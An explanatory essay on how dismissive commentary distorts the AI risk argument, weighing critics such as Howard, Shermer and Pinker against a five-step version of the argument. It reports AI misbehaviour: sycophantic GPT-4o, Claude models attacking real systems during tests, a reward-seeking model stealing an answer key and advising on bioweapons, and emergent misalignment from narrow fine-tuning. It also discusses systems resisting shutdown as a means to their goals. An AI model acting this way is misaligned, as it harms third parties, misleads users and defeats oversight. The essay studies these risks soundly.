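# Straw man versions of the AI risk argument in dismissive commentary

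## What does the AI risk argument claim, and when is a rebuttal of it a straw man?

According to the AI risk argument, AI systems more capable than people may pursue goals nobody intended and, as a result, permanently disempower or kill humanity. The argument's public following grew in the 2010s, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk took it up. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Bill Gates and others signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

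The argument has also met with much ridicule. Public critics reply that machines cannot turn evil, that software has no ambitions, that somebody could always pull the plug, or that the worry comes from the *Terminator* films. Proponents tend to answer that they never claimed otherwise and that the critics have attacked a straw man, a distorted version of what an opponent said.

Much of the debate over AI risk takes place in newspapers, interviews and blog posts. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found hardly any scholarly work that sets out the skeptical case systematically, although the media sometimes cover it extensively. A reader who first meets the AI risk argument in a column dismissing it has little to check the column against. That reader needs the argument as its proponents make it, and a rule for comparing rebuttals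 with it.

### The argument in five steps

Proponents word the argument differently, and some fold two steps into one, but most versions contain these claims:

1. Developers may build AI systems that are more capable than people.
2. Those systems will pursue goals.
3. The goals may differ from the ones the developers intended.
4. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it.
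5. A capable enough system, acting on those reasons, could permanently take power away from people, or kill them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with two decades of work on the subject, published a full statement of all five steps, *The Problem*, on its website in February 2025. On the first step, MIRI argues that human-level ability is not a natural stopping point for AI. The Go program AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player within three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add processors far more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain. MIRI expects human-level systems to lead quickly to superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds people in nearly all kinds of thinking, partly because AI can speed up AI research.

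Other proponents assume less. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith starts from the premise that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems that make and carry out plans, accurately model what gaining power over people would achieve, and perform at an advanced level on tasks that confer power in today's world. A system could do all this without outthinking people at everything.

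In the second step, a system has a "goal" in MIRI's sense if it keeps changing the world in ways that yield a particular long-term outcome. The goal need not resemble a human wish. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which never eases off out of sympathy and finds another line of play when an opponent blocks one. MIRI argues that long tasks in an unpredictable world require the same persistence, and that companies want systems that can finish long tasks. On this view, a developer cannot easily make a system useful without also making it goal-directed.

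The third step concerns misalignment, a difference between the goals a system pursues and those its developers or users intended. Proponents rely on the orthogonality thesis, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines as the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent system could, for example, aim only to count grains of sand or make paperclips. The thesis is only about what is possible, so proponents need a further claim about engineering to show what developers are likely to produce. MIRI divides this claim into two problems: choosing a goal that stays safe when a very capable system pursues it to the limit, and getting any chosen goal into the system at all. The second problem arises because training shapes outward behavior and engineers can't read what the system has learned. MIRI compares this to evolution,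 which selected people for reproductive success and produced creatures with a taste for sugar and fat.

The fourth step rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that very different final goals give a system reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already argued that a harmless goal does not guarantee a harmless system. In Bostrom's version, a system that does not value its own survival still has a reason to keep running if its goal lies in the future and its actions would help achieve it. Bostrom hedges the thesis with words such as "likely" and "many". How far it holds for the systems that companies build is a separate dispute.

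For the last step, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each week would then contain about two hundred years of thought, though MIRI grants that experiments and construction would not speed up in proportion. Carlsmith divides this step into three stages. First, some systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for which he suggests a threshold of a trillion dollars. Second, some of that power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Third, the loss counts as an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so his conclusion could hold even if nobody died.

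Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises, and the later ones assume the earlier ones, so their probabilities multiply. If each premise had a 60% chance of being true given those before it, the conclusion would have a slightly under 5% chance of being true. A person can therefore find every step more likely than not and still think catastrophe improbable. A critic of this version also needs to defeat only one premise.

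Even friendly restatements alter the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) puts Carlsmith's premises beside a plainer set of claims and warns that the two are not identical. Carlsmith requires a system to understand what power over people would bring, while the review requires it to know that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Rewording an argument does not by itself create a straw man, and readers will not mistake one version for the other because the review announces the change.

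None of the five steps mentions hatred, consciousness or films. A reader may still suspect that they depend on something of the kind without stating it, and several popular rebuttals in effect make that objection.

### How far proponents differ

People who accept some form of the argument disagree widely about how likely the outcome is, and their estimates measure different things. MIRI's document also quotes Hinton and Jan Leike, who led a team at OpenAI that worked on controlling superintelligence.

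| Who | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Upward of 90% | Extinction, if governments make no aggressive policy response in the near term |
| Jan Leike, August 2023 | 10% to 90% | An extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10%, and on another occasion more than 50% | The end of humanity within 20 years for the lower figure; "the existential threat", with no date, for the higher one |
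| Carlsmith, when he wrote | About 5% | Existential catastrophe by 2070, by way of all six premises |

Carlsmith called his own figure highly unstable, and Hinton's two figures show how much an estimate can depend on the occasion. A critic who writes that human extinction is not the default outcome contradicts MIRI but not Carlsmith, whose estimate leaves roughly a 95% chance that no such catastrophe happens by 2070 along the route he describes. Presenting that claim as an answer to "the doomers" in general would be fair to MIRI but unfair to Carlsmith.

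Proponents also disagree about what would do the harm. Swoboda and colleagues separate two routes to extinction in the literature. The first is misuse of AI or accidents with it, and they cite a case in which researchers used a system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. In the second, which they call the more prominent concern, a system pursues goals that clash with human interests. This report uses "the AI risk argument" to mean only the second, but many people who warn about AI worry mainly about misuse. The objection that software has no goals of its own doesn't answer their concern, since a terrorist would supply the goal. An objection to the bioweapons scenario also doesn't refute any of the five steps.

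Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, including the critic Joy Buolamwini and the proponent Yoshua Bengio. They settle on extinction as the primary meaning, and say that Carlsmith does not define existential risk and writes about disempowerment that ends in extinction. But the introduction to his 2022 text defines existential catastrophe, and his final premise goes only as far as disempowerment, not extinction. A newspaper columnist who makes a similar mistake is not necessarily acting in bad faith, since careful philosophers can make it too.

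### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

Logic textbooks have long described the straw man as distorting an opponent's argument and then easily refuting it. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin argued that a speaker can similarly mislead an audience without distorting anything, by choosing a weak opponent and treating that opponent as typical. Aikin and John Casey later distinguished three forms of the straw man.

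A straw man is a rebuttal aimed at a distorted version of what an opponent said. Suppose a resident asks the town council for a lower speed limit outside a school because drivers there cannot stop in time, and a councillor replies that banning cars would ruin the shops. That reply is a straw man because the resident never proposed a ban.

Suppose another supporter of the lower limit writes to the local paper that slower traffic would raise house prices. The councillor shows that it would not, and declares the campaign finished. This is a weak man, a rebuttal aimed at the weakest real version of a view and presented as if it answered all versions. The councillor may be right about house prices, but has not answered the argument that drivers cannot stop in time.

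Finally the councillor tells the meeting that "some people" regard every motorist as a murderer, though nobody in the town has said so. A rebuttal of a view that no identifiable opponent holds is called a hollow man, and it usually contains the phrase "some say", as Aikin and Casey point out in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). The phrase is a reason to look for a real opponent, but it doesn't prove that there is none, because speakers on formal occasions often leave their opponents unnamed by convention.

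All three moves can be innocent. Brian Ribeiro, in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), asked whether philosophers commit the selective kind in their ordinary teaching. *Don't Feed The Trolls* faults speakers for using the move to end a discussion too early or to suggest that the other side is not worth hearing. Someone who picks out the silliest argument against gay marriage, and says it is the silliest, misleads nobody. Likewise, a journalist who tells readers that researchers are not worried about killer robots from films is correcting a popular error, but the correction becomes a weak man if the journalist concludes from it that researchers have nothing to worry about.

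The opposite error is making somebody's argument stronger than it was, which Aikin and Casey call the iron man. Their example is the Republican politician Eric Cantor, who denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A sympathetic blogger replaced the denial with the more defensible claim that taxes fell overall during Reagan's presidency, and then accused the interviewer of dishonesty. This made the interviewer's accurate challenge look like a misrepresentation. A proponent of the AI risk argument can make the same error by answering a critic of a careless public remark with the best academic version of the argument and complaining that the critic ignored it.

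Aikin and Casey observe in *Straw man* (2017) that a straw man works only on people who do not know what the view under attack actually is. They therefore place much emphasis on the onlooking audience in their 2022 book, *Straw Man Arguments*. With a newspaper column, nearly everyone involved is part of that audience. The opponent may never reply, and few readers will look up what the opponent wrote.

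### A test for rebuttals

Three questions turn these distinctions into something a reader can apply to a particular sentence in a particular article:

1. Does the critic name a source for the claim under attack?
2. Did that source in fact make the claim?
3. Would the AI risk argument fail if the claim were false?

If the critic names nobody and a reasonable search finds nobody who made the claim, the target is a hollow man. If the search does find somebody, the critic's only fault is careless attribution. If the critic names a person who did not make the claim, or who made a materially different one, the rebuttal is a straw man. If the person did make the claim but the argument's five steps stand without it, the rebuttal is a weak man when the critic presents it as an answer to the whole argument. A claim that somebody made and that the argument needs is a legitimate target, whether or not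 the objection succeeds.

The second question requires some care with dates and persons, because of the iron man. A rebuttal should be compared with what the named source had said by then and what a critic could have found at the time. The answer to the third question depends on the version at issue, since the failure of a forecast for 2070 would count against Carlsmith's premises but not against a version without a date. A bad answer to the third question also proves little by itself, because a bad rebuttal of the AI risk argument is not evidence for it.

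The same questions apply to proponents when they describe their critics, and to people who explain the argument to a general audience.

### Don Howard's reply to Elon Musk

On July 15, 2017, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris 2017, in *Fortune*). Don Howard, a philosopher of science at the University of Notre Dame, responded with an essay, *Apocalyptomania*. He writes that the argument behind such warnings is "rarely spelled out in detail", and then sets it out himself. In his account, AI will surpass human intelligence at a moment called the singularity, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil has long predicted, and will then decide to treat people as pets, as expendable, or as a threat that it must exterminate.

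Howard names sources, chiefly Musk but also Hawking, Gates and Kurzweil, so the target is not a hollow man, at least at first sight.

Howard's account of what Musk said matches some sources but not others. e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, a transcript of the remarks on AI, does not mention pets, extermination or Kurzweil. Musk called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization, predicted that robots would do everything better than people, and asked for regulators to restrain companies that would fall behind if they slowed down alone. He did not explain why a machine would harm anyone, so Howard's complaint that nobody spells the argument out is accurate about that speech.

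Howard did not invent the part about pets. On the radio program StarTalk in 2015, Musk said people would be like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky", a remark that Motherboard's *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots* paraphrased in its headline. A year later he told a technology conference that he did not love the idea of being a house cat, as the South China Morning Post reported. But in the StarTalk interview, Musk also described how a superintelligence could cause harm. In StarTalk's transcript, *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, he says that what a superintelligence tries to optimize is "of stupendous importance", and warns against an aim as pleasant as human happiness. The system might conclude that it should kill unhappy people, or capture everyone and inject them with dopamine and serotonin. This is an example of the third of the five steps, in which a well-meant goal has a result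 nobody intended. Howard's version keeps the terrible result but leaves out the reason for it, so the machine simply decides against people.

Hawking had also given the reason, and at greater length. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduced his answers to questions from the public that October. Hawking compared people to ants whose hill lies in the way of a hydroelectric project, and explained that a system with almost any goal would probably seek to survive and acquire resources as a means to it. Work by Omohundro and Bostrom had also been in print for years. It would be unfair to hold Howard to Carlsmith or MIRI, who wrote later, but Hawking, whom he names, had set out the middle of the argument in a few plain paragraphs. On this point, Howard's essay attacks a mild straw man. Proponents do say that a superintelligence might see people as a threat. MIRI lists competition for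 control among its reasons to expect extinction, since people could build a rival system. Howard's summary made the conclusion easier to laugh at by leaving out the reasons for it.

The answer to the third question differs among Howard's objections. He calls technological forecasting hopeless, citing a 1937 report to President Roosevelt that missed nuclear energy, radar and computers, and he doubts that Kurzweil's growth curves extend to AI. Both points could be right without refuting the five steps, which set no date. Hawking had told his questioners to trust nobody who claimed to know when human-level AI would arrive. The objection is fair against Kurzweil, but it is a weak man as an answer to everyone Howard names.

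His next objection is to the first step of the argument. Howard writes that AI development is all "domain specific", with one system for driving and another for translation, that the market demands specialized systems, and that no one is trying to build a universal AI. This is a legitimate target, because the argument would have been in serious trouble if that had been true and had stayed true. But it was not true even then. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) identified 45 active projects that November, most of them academic or corporate. Howard later gave up the point. In his 2023 essay *AI vs The Bomb*, he says that developers talk about general AI as their goal, and objects that none of them knows what the phrase means.

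Both essays also argue that assigning infinite negative value to an outcome makes it impossible to weigh costs against benefits. Any probability above zero, multiplied by that value, gives minus infinity, so every course of action with even the slightest chance of doom comes out equally bad. The reasoning is correct, but Howard names nobody who calculates this way, and the five steps assign no values at all. An estimate of 5% or 90% deserves attention even if the loss is finite. The objection would have more force against a proponent who thought the probability tiny and based the case on the size of the loss, and a very large finite loss would raise a milder form of the same problem. Without such a proponent, the objection is close to a hollow man.

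The standard in *Don't Feed The Trolls* also covers tone. Howard writes of "fear mongers" who "fantasize", and closes with Chicken Little, the bird who thought the sky was falling, which encourages readers to stop listening. The 2023 essay brings up Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, though the statement it criticizes mentions nothing of the kind. The essay also contains Howard's best objection, a demand for evidence that misrepresents nobody. Physicists can explain in detail how nuclear weapons would kill most of humanity, by blast, fallout and a darkened sky, and Howard finds no comparable science behind forecasts of extinction by AI.

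## Does the argument need AI to turn evil?

None of the five steps requires a machine to hate anyone, yet critics often reassure the public that machines will not become evil. In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists and writers for their views on machines that think. The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, saw no reason to believe that smarter machines "will become evil, manipulative, self-interested". The psychologist Robert Provine (2015), in *Irrational Machines and Humans*, told readers not to fear the "malevolent toaster".

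Pagel was arguing against Hawking, who told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could bring about the "end of the human race," a phrase Pagel borrows. Hawking gave no motive in that sentence, so Pagel added the evil himself, although the self-interest on his list is closer to what proponents say. Provine's toaster is probably just a joke and doesn't represent anyone's actual fear.

### Michael Shermer and the *Bulletin*

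Michael Shermer founded the Skeptics Society and publishes its magazine, *Skeptic*. In his March column *Apocalypse A.I.*, Shermer (2017) gave four reasons to doubt that AI will bring doomsday. He argued that doomsday requires a long chain of events, any of which might fail; that AI develops slowly enough for engineers to add safeguards; that forecasters wrongly model machines on people; and that a computer would need emotions to "want" something.

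In a longer article for *Skeptic*, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, Shermer writes that expecting an "evil" superintelligence means assuming a computer with traits such as competitiveness, vengeance and bellicosity. He suspects that the mostly male writers of stories about evil AI project these traits onto machines, and he doubts that any programmer would bother to include them.

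Torres (2017) quoted this passage that October in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and called the evil superintelligence a myth. According to Torres, the concern is misaligned goals, and no serious AI expert worries about an evil machine. Torres illustrates the concern much as Hawking had, with ants that die when people build a suburb. A machine doesn't need feelings to do damage, since a bulldozer will wreck a city if somebody wedges its throttle forward with a shoe. Torres adds that Shermer mentions the problem of mismatched goals but never answers it.

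### How harm follows from a harmless wish

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, uses the myth of King Midas to explain the problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The wish came true exactly as worded, so his food turned to gold and he starved. He had left out everything he took for granted, such as being able to eat. In an article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, Russell imagines a robot that pursues its objective "brilliantly to the destruction of mankind". Competence makes the outcome worse, because a clumsy robot with the same objective would fail before it did much harm.

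Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the problem to the way engineers have always built AI, which is to fix an objective and design a system to optimize it. This works in chess, where the rules define winning, but in ordinary life people cannot write down everything they care about. Torres gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible, and arrives covered in vomit after the car has run somebody over. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports that Russell admitted his own 1994 textbook had missed this difficulty.

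Steven Pinker objects that a brilliant machine would know what Midas meant. In a passage that Shermer quotes in *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* (*Skeptic*, 2024), a later version of his article, Pinker finds it absurd that an AI could be clever enough to rewire brains and yet cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. The objection works against a careless telling of the Midas story, in which the machine is too literal. Current language models usually grasp what people mean. But a system can understand a wish and still pursue a different goal if its training rewarded that goal.

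This happened on a small scale with ChatGPT in April 2025:

1. OpenAI wanted the chatbot to help people explore ideas and make decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes the personality it had in mind as useful, supportive and respectful of different values.
2. Training needs something a computer can count, and nobody can count supportiveness directly. As Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* relates, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to answers.
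3. A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased someone at that moment. It doesn't show that the answer did them any good. OpenAI later said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and that the changes had weakened its main reward signal.
4. The company released the updated model on April 25. It flattered people, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

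OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Nobody at the company had wanted a chatbot that encouraged rash decisions, and the model needed no ill will to become one. But the case illustrates only the third of the five steps. The model did not resist its withdrawal or gain any power. The thumbs-up signal was also one of several changes, so it may not have been the only cause.

More capable systems have since done more damage in the same indifferent way. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and pursued the exercise recklessly, but it found no goals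 beyond the exercise. One model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the target was real. Another carried on, and when researchers reran the episode, it stopped only after they gave it unambiguous proof.

An experiment by Anthropic researchers suggests that such recklessness may come from how a model is trained. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model attacked outside companies to steal an answer key and gave advice on biological weapons because that seemed likely to score well with a grader. The same model had never made an unauthorized attack before this training. It did harm when harm earned a high score but appeared well behaved when no grader was evident, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself.

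### The verdict on Shermer

The three questions from the test for rebuttals give a fairly clear result. Shermer names his opponents, among them Bostrom, Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, but the views he reports from them don't involve malicious AI. The 2017 *Skeptic* article describes the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario as less evil than "amoral", and it distinguishes amoral machines that destroy people inadvertently from malevolent ones that enslave or exterminate them. The March column quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, who allows that a superintelligent system might start consuming resources "accidentally or maliciously". The third question is even easier to answer, since the argument's five steps hold even if no machine ever feels vengeful.

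Shermer's passage about evil is therefore a straw man if it is meant as an answer to the people he names. He knew the amoral version of the argument, since he had described it correctly a few pages earlier. An attentive reader of the whole article could notice the switch, but not someone who read only the passage about vengeance.

The verdict does not apply to the rest of Shermer's case. His claim that wanting requires feeling is a legitimate objection to the second step, whether or not it is correct. His remark about the long chain of events resembles Carlsmith's own warning that six fairly likely premises can have an unlikely conclusion. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes that remark as a sign that professional skeptics are disposed to question everything. That disposition may explain why Shermer made the remark, but it does not show that the remark is wrong.

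By 2024 Shermer was telling readers to forget the Hollywood version with its malevolent robots. The 2024 article also recommends a Center for AI Safety document that lists "rogue AIs" among four risks worth discussing. The document's summary of that risk includes the idea that an AI might have instrumental reasons to seek power. Shermer still thinks AI is very likely not an existential threat, but by then he was addressing the argument that people concerned about AI risk actually make.

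### Systems that people build to do harm

Torres's statement that no serious expert worries about an evil AI also goes too far, because somebody could build one on purpose. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, considers this the strongest argument against the skeptics. A critic can say that any particular accident will not happen or that engineers will prevent it, but Yampolskiy sees no comparable reply to the possibility that someone will deliberately design a dangerous system. He reports that some senior researchers got in touch about an earlier paper on malevolent AI because they feared its effect on research funding.

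Shermer conceded part of this in 2024, when he wrote that terrorists might program destructive emotions into an AI, but he called this "a human nature problem, not a computer nature issue". The distinction is reasonable for the AI risk argument, which leaves out deliberate misuse. Yampolskiy can count the case in his favor because he uses "AI risk" for every kind of harm from AI, from invasions of privacy to extinction. But Shermer denied in his title that AI is an existential threat at all, and a terrorist's AI could kill people even if the fault lay in human nature.

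Yampolskiy also lists the objection that a malevolent AI would be no worse than malevolent people. That depends on how much the AI adds to what its owner could do alone. An AI that helps a criminal write threatening letters adds little, while one that designs a new pathogen could add a great deal. Defenders will have AI as well. Yampolskiy's argument shows that deliberate harm is possible, which few people dispute, but does little to show how large the harm would be. His conclusion that it makes denying AI risk "scientifically unsound" applies only to people who deny every danger from AI.

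A deliberate case can also become an accidental one. Someone might build a system to attack a single enemy, then find that it takes the attack further than planned or resists being called off. The system is then pursuing a goal its builder did not intend, and the AI risk argument applies.

### Malice that nobody asked for

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model can become malicious without anyone setting out to make it so, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Until then, it was reasonable to assume that this couldn't happen. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the 6,000 examples contained computer code with security holes and nothing about ethics or politics. Afterwards, the model praised dictators and recommended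 crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The rate reached about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), and the effect also appeared in an open model from the Qwen family. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. Even an affected model gives ordinary answers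 most of the time.

Other researchers soon produced the same effect without training on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and when the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers instead of showing it examples.

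Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the effect in four smaller open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, asked it the eight standard questions 30 times each, and had another AI model grade the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. After training on good advice from the same fields, less than 0.5% were.

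Not every kind of bad training has this result. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, and it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a separate experiment in which Anthropic found wider effects from cheating.

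### Why narrow training spreads

According to the leading explanation, a language model first learns to imitate the many kinds of speakers found in an enormous amount of text. Later training selects one of them, a helpful assistant. If a developer then trains the assistant to slip security holes into people's code, the examples fit a malicious or sarcastic character better than a helpful one, and training strengthens that character in every context. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) sets out this account and notes that it does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether the character explains everything the model does.

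Wang and colleagues looked for the character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", controlled the behavior most strongly. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same study, reports that the feature responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal and a fictional villain. The written reasoning of some of the o3-mini models also referred to a "bad boy persona".

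OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning weakens features connected with the helpful assistant, in addition to strengthening villainous ones, and that restoring the weakened features can repair the model. Vetter and colleagues saw the same pattern in open models. They also traced the harmful features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs that an AI model had written from the same material did. Evidently the form or phrasing of the training examples matters as well as their villainous content.

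Nadaf tested whether the harmful character exists before fine-tuning begins. From an untouched Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, he extracted the internal pattern that separates a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the untouched model raised them to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model, but it comes from a single model, and blocking the pattern also removed the narrow behavior the training was supposed to teach. Nadaf's results also complicate the original finding about intention, because code framed as educational led to slightly more misaligned answers in his model than plain insecure code, not fewer.

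*Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026) argues for a different explanation, that training a model against beliefs it has already learned can itself cause misalignment. It builds on an earlier finding that training on invalid solutions to math problems made models more inclined to evil.

These experiments undermine Shermer's premise that a machine would be malicious only if a programmer deliberately made it so, which he thought none would bother to do. Researchers trained models only to write faulty code or give bad car advice, and the models took on a malicious manner as well. Some proponents of the risk argument were also too quick to dismiss this possibility. In a 2018 conversation that the pseudonymous blogger skluug quotes in a defense of *Terminator* comparisons, the podcaster Sam Harris called spontaneous malice a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky replied that nobody sensible expected computers to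 acquire a wish to hurt people without a cause. His claim fits the experiments better, because emergent misalignment does have a cause in the training data.

These results support the AI risk argument less than headlines about evil chatbots might suggest. Recommending a bank robbery is alarming, but it is far from pursuing a lasting goal or gaining power. The results do support the argument's third step, because training gave the models a trait that nobody had chosen. Even if developers removed all malice from their models, the reward-seeking model that Qi and colleagues trained would still attack other people's computers to get a better score.

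The damage may also be easy to repair. OpenAI used only 120 examples of secure code to bring a misaligned GPT-4o back to 0% misaligned answers on its test questions. But *Knowingly Wrong* describes later work in which similar repairs only hid the problem. The models passed general tests and still gave misaligned answers when a question resembled their original training.

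## Does the argument need AI to have human-like ambition?

Other critics focus more on ambition than on malice. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and thinks the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In his account, despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped the brain of one species of primate. He finds it telling that many forecasters never imagine AI developing "along female lines", good at solving problems and with no desire to dominate.

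Pinker later repeated the argument with new illustrations. In *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an excerpt from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, he compared the fear of an AI takeover to a fear that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will swoop down and seize cattle. He said a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. A year later, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he denied that any law turns intelligent agents into "ruthless megalomaniacs".

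In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), neuroscientist Tony Zador and Facebook AI scientist Yann LeCun made the evolutionary version of the argument. They write that people associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped human ancestors gain rank and reproduce. They argue that AI never went through natural selection and never needed a survival instinct, so its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They point to orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals but live mostly alone, and whose females do not seek dominance.

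The best form of this rebuttal starts from the origin of human motives. People compete for status and resources because ancestors who did so left more descendants. An engineer who wants a system to drive a car or predict an epidemic has no reason to copy those motives, and the system will work without them. Baumeister (2015), in *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous*, adds that a computer, which is neither alive nor a product of evolution, doesn't care about survival. Pagel likewise limits self-interest to things that want to stay alive or reproduce. These points are a sound warning against assuming that an intelligent machine must resemble a human, and proponents of the AI risk argument agree with them.

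But even if evolution explains why animals want to survive, an AI could have a different reason to survive. The AI researcher Alexander Turner makes this point in a *review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He also credits Zador and LeCun with asking a good question about why the objective people choose for an AI would favor seeking power.

### Power as a means to something else

MIRI had already offered an answer. Pinker's line about alpha males first appeared in November 2014, in the comments on Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay on the Edge website. Edge's introduction named Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* as part of the background, so readers could reasonably take the comments as answers to Bostrom. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*, MIRI welcomed Pinker's view that goals are extraneous to intelligence, which is the orthogonality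 thesis. MIRI denied that anyone at the institute expected AI to behave like a megalomaniac. It was concerned that taking over the world would help with almost any goal. A system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would do best by turning all available resources into computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt it.

The argument's fourth step rests on this idea, which is the instrumental convergence thesis of Omohundro and Bostrom. Besides survival and resources, their examples of widely useful goals include self-improvement and keeping the same goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that self-improvement is useful because a more capable system is better at reaching its goal. A paperclip maximizer also has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it into a paperclip minimizer, because the world would then probably contain fewer paperclips.

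Tarsney (2025) suggests in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of these are forms of power. None of them is a drive in Pinker's sense, because the system values them only for what they help it do. Even a shmoo, which wants to be eaten, has a reason to stay alive until then. If it is locked in a shed where it will starve uneaten, a sufficiently ingenious shmoo will try to get out.

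MIRI went further than Bostrom. It replied that wiping people out is the most effective way to satisfy almost any goal, whereas Bostrom argues only that certain intermediate goals are useful for many final ones, so many agents will probably pursue them. A critic could fairly attribute the stronger claim to MIRI and attack it, but Pinker didn't. In his 2015 essay, he repeated the passage about alpha males almost word for word and didn't mention MIRI's reply, which he may never have seen.

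### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell's shorter version is that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". He used it in a *Vanity Fair* interview, where he called LeCun's denial that machines would have a self-preservation instinct "mathematically false". The two argued about it directly in September 2019, after LeCun shared the *Scientific American* article online. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

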